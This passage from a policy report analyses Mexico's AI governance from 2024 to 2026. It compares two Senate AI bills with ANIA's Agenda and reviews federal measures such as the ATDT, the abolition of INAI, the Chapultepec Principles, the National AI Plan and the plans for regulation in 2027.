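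Instead, legislators filed more bills. Guerra Mena proposed her own general law three months after the talks began. In February 2026 Karina Isabel Ruiz Ruiz, a Morena senator, filed a bill for a separate national law, and a bill on AI-generated content followed in March. Legislators get public credit for bills with their names on them, which may explain why they put less effort into a shared text.

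Zapata's commission said on 21 April 2026 that it was ready to present a bill. On 30 April it announced that it was preparing a legal framework and a national plan, but the ordinary session ended that week without a bill reaching the floor. In June, La Verdad's *Morena impulsa ley de IA* (2026) reported that Jiménez was promoting a law in the Chamber of Deputies to protect users and punish abuses. The science committees of both chambers began a joint agenda around the start of July. *Comisiones de Ciencia respaldan regular IA y redes sociales para menores* (Torres, 2026) reported that they supported studying rules on children's use of AI, a much narrower subject than the general law.

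### Two Senate bills compared with the Agenda

Guerra Mena's bill, *Ley General para el Uso y Control de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), and Ruiz Ruiz's, *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, both cover the public and private sectors. Neither senator would wait for a constitutional amendment.

| | The Agenda | Guerra Mena, December 2025 | Ruiz Ruiz, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | National Digital Agency with an AI office | National AI Agency, with a national centre and a council | Regulatory agency under SECIHTI, the science ministry |
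| Risk classes | Risk-based rules, no reported classes | Limited and high risk, plus banned practices | No fixed classes; the agency would classify systems; some banned uses |
| Sandbox | Recommended | None | None |
| Penalties | None reported | Fines, closures, bans on using AI, prison for up to 40 years | Warnings, proportional fines, suspension, withdrawal from the market, closure |
| Cites ANIA or the Agenda | – | No | No |
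| Status | Advisory | Not passed | In committee in July 2026, not passed |

Guerra Mena's bill has more than 120 articles and is much stricter than anything in the accounts of the Agenda. It would ban the sale of any AI system that the federal authorities had not evaluated and authorised. This undermines the bill's own risk classes, since even limited-risk products would need permission. The high-risk class is very broad, and includes legal search engines and any system that public servants use in their work, as well as systems that count votes or control the electricity grid.

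Some of the other provisions would be hard to enforce. One forbids companies to replace human labour with AI but does not define replacement. ANIA had assumed that automation would displace some workers and proposed retraining them. Guerra Mena's bill also requires employers to train their staff and protects workers from dismissal for not knowing how to use AI, which is closer to ANIA's approach. The bill would make AI an "electronic person" with no rights but with obligations, including compensating people it harms. A program has no money, so in practice victims would have to rely on the bill's separate liability rules for developers, companies and hospitals.

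On copyright, she would stop people from profiting from AI-generated text, images, music and software. One exception would allow AI to contribute up to 20% of a project if the AI was trained only on the creators' own work. Few users of commercial AI models could meet that condition, because they do not choose the training data.

The environmental chapter is more practical. It would require data centres to use at least one of three cooling or heat-reuse methods where feasible, meet a minimum energy-efficiency standard and avoid excessive use of drinking water. Energy-intensive projects would need an environmental assessment. These rules go well beyond ANIA's proposal to measure and reduce data centres' effects, and partly address the criticism that the Agenda did too little about scarce resources.

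Ruiz Ruiz wrote a shorter bill and left more to the regulator. Her proposed agency would coordinate national policy, investigate complaints, issue technical standards and give federal bodies binding opinions on the AI systems they buy. Within 180 days, the agency would have to start work and the executive would have to publish a national AI strategy. The accounts of the Agenda mention no such deadlines. The bill also recognises five neurorights, including mental privacy and protection from undue neurological manipulation.

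Under her bill, companies could face penalties for using an unauthorised high-risk system or lacking a required certificate, but no article defines high risk or sets out how to obtain authorisation or certification. The agency would have to fill these gaps before companies could know how to comply. Fines would depend on the damage, risk or benefit involved, with no stated maximum. The agency would also answer to SECIHTI, so one ministry would oversee AI regulation while promoting and funding AI research.

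### Resemblance and citation

Both senators propose a central agency, a national plan or strategy, rules based on risk, and more AI education, all of which ANIA had also wanted. Ruiz Ruiz also proposes neurorights, which is the most distinctive similarity to the Agenda because few AI laws include them. But Chile had put neurorights in its constitution in 2021, and Lagunes had filed a neurorights bill after the Agenda was published.

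The senators' citations suggest that they drew on sources other than the Agenda. Guerra Mena quotes the European Union's definition of AI and lists three references: a newspaper article about AI companies, a podcast episode on AI and the environment, and a TED talk by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. She almost certainly knew about the Agenda, because Mexico Business News quoted her in its report on ANIA's presentation to the Senate. Ruiz Ruiz relies heavily on a paper about a national AI strategy and the value of sandboxes, but she left sandboxes out of her bill's articles. The paper appears to date from March 2024, two months before the Agenda.

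The bills' definitions of AI are another useful test of ANIA's influence, since definitions are the easiest part of a policy document to copy. In their articles, both senators' bills define AI as a field that creates programs imitating human intelligence, which is closer to the 2018 strategy's definition than to the OECD one that ANIA adopted. Legislators often use ideas without credit, so the lack of citations does not prove that ANIA had no influence. But the texts alone give no good reason to treat either bill as a product of the Agenda.

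### The position in late 2026

At a meeting at UNAM's legal research institute in September 2026, Zapata defended a flexible general law based on principles. He wanted the public, private, academic and social sectors to share in governing AI, with self-regulation for some systems. The law would also require the state to issue a national AI strategy. These ideas are closer to ANIA's than the two senators' bills are, although others held them too. The deputy Hugo Luna Vázquez wanted a short law as a "flight plan", with separate reforms for health, education, finance and intellectual property.

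*Avanza ley de IA entre alertas por falta de una estrategia nacional* (Navarrete Lezama, 2026) reports that the experts at the meeting were more worried about the lack of a national vision. Salma Jalife, president of Centro México Digital, said Mexico lacked the investment, infrastructure and skills to develop its own technology. She also questioned writing rules before understanding the systems they would govern. Her colleague Alberto Farca called for better use of public data. Pablo Pruneda of UNAM thought Mexico had started late and should learn from European, American and Chinese regulation without copying it. In November, *¿Qué ley de IA necesita México?* (López-Portillo, 2026) likewise argued for rules that protect rights and encourage innovation without making the country dependent on foreign technology.

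The commission was still drafting in October. HoyTamaulipas' *Senado busca regular inteligencia artificial ante riesgos para empleos y privacidad* (2026) describes the event "MeetUp Claude", where Zapata said that the commission was considering contributions from specialists, companies and academics. The speakers included representatives of Santander's Mexican bank, the medical booking company Doctoralia and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's representative argued that foreign rules would not necessarily suit Mexico. Companies know how their products work, but they also have an interest in light rules. Microsoft's role in the ANIA study raised the same difficulty.

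On 24 November the Academia Mexicana de la Comunicación, a body of communication specialists, reported that 12 of its academics had reviewed an AI bill in the Senate and made 58 proposals. It had also joined discussions of a separate bill that the deputies Patricia Mercado and Mariana Benítez were preparing, according to Quadratín's *Presenta AMDC ante Senado 58 propuestas para ley de IA* (2026). Congress's ordinary session ends on 15 December, which leaves little time to pass the general law that legislators had expected by the end of the year.

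## Federal AI policy since October 2024, compared with the Agenda

ANIA's main request to the executive was to include AI in the National Development Plan and the National Digital Strategy. Claudia Sheinbaum became president on 1 October 2024, and her government has since created a digital agency, issued ethical principles and written a separate plan for AI. It also abolished INAI, the data protection institute that had contributed to the Agenda.

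The table compares the main federal measures with what ANIA recommended. "Adopted" means only that the government did what ANIA wanted, for whatever reason.

| The Agenda | Federal measures by early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the National Development Plan | A chapter on innovation, none on AI | Partly matched |
| AI in the National Digital Strategy | A separate National AI Plan | Partly matched |
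| A national digital agency | The ATDT | Adopted |
| An AI office to coordinate the government's work | A team that builds AI software | Partly matched |
| A stronger data protection authority | INAI abolished, its powers moved to a ministry | Contradicted |
| New rules on personal data | A new law on data held by private parties | Partly matched |
| Human supervision, transparency, indigenous languages | Voluntary principles | Partly matched |
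| Hardware with public and private money | A supercomputer with federal money | Partly matched |
| AI centres of excellence | A national laboratory, announced in 2025 | Partly matched |
| Training in AI for workers and students | Free courses at a public centre | Partly matched |
| Regulatory sandboxes for AI | No known measure | Absent |
| Neurorights | No known measure | Absent |

### The development plan and the AI plan

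The government published its National Development Plan for 2025–2030 in April 2025. AI is not among the plan's four general themes or its three cross-cutting ones, which are women's equality, public innovation for national technological development, and the rights of indigenous and Afro-Mexican communities. It would fit best under innovation, but that chapter takes up only about five of the document's roughly 200 pages. UNESCO had wanted the plan to include a national AI strategy, which would have made AI a priority for ministries' own programmes, but the plan does not include one.

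The government presented a National AI Plan a year later, in April 2026, but few people noticed it until September, according to Aristegui Noticias' *México busca consolidar 'soberanía tecnológica' con Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). The plan combines ethics, training and infrastructure, and its main theme is technological sovereignty. It defines this as a society's collective ability to direct scientific innovation towards its people's interests. It also describes the national digital strategy as a way to avoid dependence on foreign corporations. This is the closest the government has come to meeting ANIA's second request.

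The ATDT wrote the plan, and Salazar reports that it became active in September by the president's decision. He calls it well structured and realistic, since it starts from the capacities and infrastructure Mexico already has. But he points out that it is neither a law nor a decree and includes no mechanisms for carrying it out. He thinks it could become the basis for future regulation.

The next president can therefore legally drop the AI plan, as was true of the 2018 strategy. The plan does have an advantage over the Agenda, because the agency that wrote it has staff and a budget, unlike ANIA. It also has more time before a change of president than the 2018 strategy had, because Sheinbaum's term runs until 2030, whereas Peña Nieto launched his strategy in his last year in office.

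### The ATDT and SECIHTI

The Digital Transformation and Telecommunications Agency (ATDT), created by a decree published on 28 November 2024, is the clearest match between federal policy and the Agenda. Its sector programme for 2025–2030 lists its duties as making and directing policy on digital inclusion, digital government, information technology and telecommunications, with the aim of technological sovereignty. The agency's head, José Antonio Peña Merino, has ministerial rank.

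Sheinbaum's experience governing Mexico City probably explains the match. She set up a similar agency there, also under Peña Merino, more than five years before ANIA presented the Agenda. She had good reasons to repeat that model with or without ANIA's advice.

The ATDT's "AI factory" is the closest thing to the AI office ANIA proposed, but it mostly builds software. It has 20 specialists and works on customs, patents and public services (Hernández, 2026, *ATDT crea fábrica de IA para aduanas, patentes y servicios públicos*). Its models answer citizens' questions, assess risks and automate procedures (Aguilar Alcántara, 2026, *Fábrica de Inteligencia Artificial de la ATDT desarrolla soluciones para mejorar servicios*). One product, Ventanilla 24/7, lets people describe what they need in everyday language and directs them to the right federal procedure.

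The AI plan gives the factory 100 experts and six priority projects in its first year. The figure of 100 may include people from other teams or institutions who contribute to projects. A team of 20 could build several useful tools, but it could not also review the AI systems of the whole federal government. If the ATDT took on that review, it would have to supervise its own products as well as those of other agencies.

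The reform of November 2024 also turned the science council, Conahcyt, into a ministry, SECIHTI, under Rosaura Ruiz Gutiérrez. SECIHTI covers research and advanced education, and shares responsibility for AI ethics with the ATDT. Mexico previously had no authority with a strong claim to be responsible for AI and now has two, but a company or citizen with a complaint about an AI system still has no single place to take it.

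### The end of INAI

A constitutional reform published on 20 December 2024 abolished INAI and several other autonomous bodies. In March 2025 new laws gave INAI's powers over personal data to the anti-corruption ministry, the Secretaría Anticorrupción y Buen Gobierno. The government argued that the autonomous bodies were expensive and duplicated the work of ministries.

This contradicts the Agenda, because ANIA wanted a stronger data protection authority. The minister who now oversees data protection answers to the president, unlike INAI's commissioners. If a federal agency trained a model on medical or tax records without a legal basis, people would have to complain to another part of the same government. INAI lacked a quorum in 2023, but the Senate could have solved that by filling its vacant seats.

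The same reform ended the autonomy of the competition and telecommunications regulators, which ANIA had also wanted to strengthen. New bodies within the executive replaced both, and the telecommunications body is part of the ATDT.

The new laws did partly meet another of ANIA's requests, for Congress to update the rules on personal data. One of the March laws replaced the 2010 law on data held by private parties. The new law lets people object to automated processing that evaluates them without human intervention and significantly affects them. For example, a customer could object if a bank's algorithm refused them a loan. The effect of this right will depend on how actively the ministry enforces it.

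### The Chapultepec Principles

SECIHTI and the ATDT issued their main statement on AI ethics on 29 January 2026, at a forum in the National Museum of Anthropology in Mexico City. Secihti y ATDT's *Principios de Chapultepec* (2026) has ten principles:

1. AI should expand rights and never reduce them. This includes checking continually whether a system's data reproduce discrimination, and not using AI to deceive the public.
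2. People must be responsible for every decision that AI supports.
3. If nobody can explain a decision, nobody should automate it.
4. Citizens, academics, communities, social organisations and businesses should take part in decisions about AI.
5. AI is valuable only if it improves everyone's well-being.
6. Before automating a task, the government should understand whom and what this will affect, including the environment.
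7. Strategic technology should meet the country's needs and help it decide for itself.
8. Mexico needs better education in AI at all levels, retraining and interdisciplinary research.
9. AI should reflect the country's cultures and languages, so Mexico should build collections of text and speech in indigenous languages.
10. Data are a public good, and those who use them must protect their quality, security and privacy.

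The third principle could have the largest effect. Taken literally, it would rule out using a large neural network to decide who receives a benefit, since even the network's developers cannot fully explain its outputs. The two institutions describe the principle more loosely, saying that people should know when an automated system supported a decision, understand "reasonably" how the government reached it, and be able to reconstruct the process. An agency could probably meet these requirements by recording the data, the model's output and the official's reasons.

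Secihti y ATDT's *Presentan Declaración de ética y buenas prácticas para el uso y desarrollo* (2026), the press release that announced the principles, describes them as a non-binding guide that public, private and social organisations can adopt voluntarily. The principles include no deadline, penalty or complaints procedure. Several, including those on responsibility and on effects, deal mainly with government, so adopting them all would place few demands on a private company.

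The principles share much with ANIA's work, including human supervision, transparency, indigenous languages, retraining and technological sovereignty. But UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation already contained most of the shared ideas. Neurorights or a sandbox would have been better evidence of ANIA's influence, and the principles include neither. The principles go further than ANIA on the environment because they would have the government consider energy and natural resources before it builds a system.

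The ministries' principles and press release don't mention ANIA or the Agenda, and neither does Aristegui Noticias' account of the AI plan. The omission is most noticeable in the fourth principle, which calls for permanent spaces where citizens, academics, communities and companies can discuss AI, because ANIA had been trying to provide such a space since 2023. The government held its own forum instead, with legislators and specialists from universities, the public sector and social organisations. Three panels discussed the state's relations with citizens, social rights and national development. The organisers hoped the forum would contribute to public policy and to bills in Congress.

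### The federal impact assessment guide

Under the sixth principle, the government should assess the social, territorial and environmental effects of AI systems before and during their use, but the principle includes no method for doing so. A method already existed in the principles and impact analysis guide for AI systems in the federal public administration, which Peña Nieto's digital strategy office wrote in 2018 and the OECD lists in its database.

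The guide drew on a Canadian model. Officials planning an AI system answer questions about the data it will use, how much it will do without human involvement, and its likely effects on people, companies and the government's own work. The answers show how large the system's impact could be, and systems with a larger impact need more safeguards. For example, a tool that sorts incoming emails would need fewer safeguards than one that selects households for a tax inspection.

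This is close to the Agenda's risk-based approach, but the guide is six years older, so ANIA cannot have inspired it. The guide covers federal agencies but not state governments or private companies. The Chapultepec Principles do not mention it or require its use. Making it compulsory for federal agencies would be one of the cheapest ways to put the sixth principle into practice. Somebody outside the agency would need to check the answers, because officials who want to buy a system have a reason to understate its impact.

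### Computing, the laboratory and training

The largest investment is in the Coatlicue supercomputer, which the government announced in November 2025. Its planned speed of 314 petaflops (314 quadrillion calculations a second) would make it the most powerful in Latin America. The AI plan put the cost at about 6 billion pesos (over $300 million) and scheduled construction to start in June 2026. In September, Salazar still described its capacities as "potential", so researchers could not yet use it.

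Coatlicue partly addresses the criticism that the Agenda neglected large-scale computing. It also departs from ANIA's preference for joint public and private funding, since the plan describes it as a federal investment. Public ownership lets the government give universities and ministries access they could not afford commercially, but taxpayers alone bear the risk that the machine will be late or, because AI hardware improves quickly, soon out of date. Coatlicue will also need continuing spending on electricity, staff and replacement chips.

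The government has spent much less, $7 million, on modernising a data centre in Aguascalientes that stores national information. It is preparing a second site in Tulancingo.

The status of the national AI laboratory is unclear. The government presented the project in April 2025 as a way to bring specialists together on scientific strategies of national importance (Martinez, 2025, *Sheinbaum presenta proyecto del laboratorio nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*). Latin Times' *Artificial Intelligence* describes it as one of four initiatives, alongside more scientific education from childhood, engineering services, and a scheme with the development bank to finance innovation in small and medium-sized companies. The laboratory was supposed to create the conditions for government and business to use AI, much like the centres of excellence that ANIA wanted. But Aristegui Noticias does not list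 it among the AI plan's projects a year later, so the government may have delayed it or moved its work to the AI factory.

Training has advanced further. The Public Centre for Training in AI opened with a first intake of 10,000 students for free technology courses. The centre provides some of the continuing training ANIA wanted, but it does not replace teaching AI in schools, and its first intake is small for a workforce of about 60 million. Fourteen global technology companies are partners in the programme. They bring expertise and probably save the government money, but they also have an interest in teaching students to use their own products, which is in tension with a plan to reduce dependence on foreign corporations.

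### What outside observers find

Until 2025, observers agreed that Mexico had no national AI strategy. Secihti itself repeated UNESCO's finding that it had none in slides from that year. Robles Belmont and Sued argue that Mexico lacks a shared vision of AI. Their study appeared in February 2026, but the journal had accepted it in October 2025, before the government presented the AI plan.

Since then, critics have mostly complained about the plan's quality and the government's ability to carry it out. Hora Cero's *La Estrategia Nacional de IA* (2026), an October column, calls the plan the country's first national AI strategy, overlooking the one from 2018. Its headline describes the plan as arriving late and without scheduling everything it promises, the same weakness the Agenda seems to have had.

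The column also reports that Mexico scored 47.03 out of 100 in the 2025 Latin American AI Index, ranking eighth of 18 countries. The regional average was 42.63, and Chile scored 23.5 points higher than Mexico. These are overall scores, so they are not comparable with the much lower score for vision and institutions that UNESCO had cited. They also predate the AI plan, so at most they show that Mexico was a little above average before it had one. That was probably due more to its companies, universities and data than to federal policy.

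El Economista's *México tiene una política de IA, pero está rezagada frente a otras* (2026) reports a second, less favourable comparison. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, ranked Mexico last in a sample of emerging economies for the government's capacity to carry out AI projects. The newspaper adds that Mexico had barely begun to deploy the infrastructure, training and public projects in its plan.

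Mexico now has a national AI strategy in the sense that most countries use the term, because the AI plan sets out goals and projects for the federal government. If a strategy must also assign duties and include a way to enforce them, Salazar's description suggests that Mexico still lacks one.

### A debate on regulation in 2027

Sheinbaum has moved slowly towards regulation. In July 2026 her government began forums on social networks and AI, which focused on protecting children (Uribe, 2026, *Inician foros sobre regulación de redes e IA*). On 24 September she opposed a ban on AI and called for a debate among experts and citizens (Uribe, 2026, *Sheinbaum llama al debate sobre impacto de la IA en el mundo*).

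On 3 December Sheinbaum went further and called regulation "indispensable". Gutierrez (2026), in *Sheinbaum considera indispensable regular la inteligencia artificial en México*, reports that specialists and legislators will begin discussing it in forums in 2027. Since Morena and its allies control Congress, this timetable means a general AI law is unlikely to pass before the end of 2026, although some had expected it to.

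According to *México no puede quedarse atrás en la regulación de la IA* (Castillo Vázquez, 2026), the forums will cover AI in education, business, public services and other areas, as well as data centres. These subjects overlap heavily with those of the Senate working tables that ANIA held in 2023. Sheinbaum said Mexico should not fall behind other countries but needed the discussion to avoid making a mistake. She added that she had recently asked a visitor from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for its views on regulation, and that the company had shared them.
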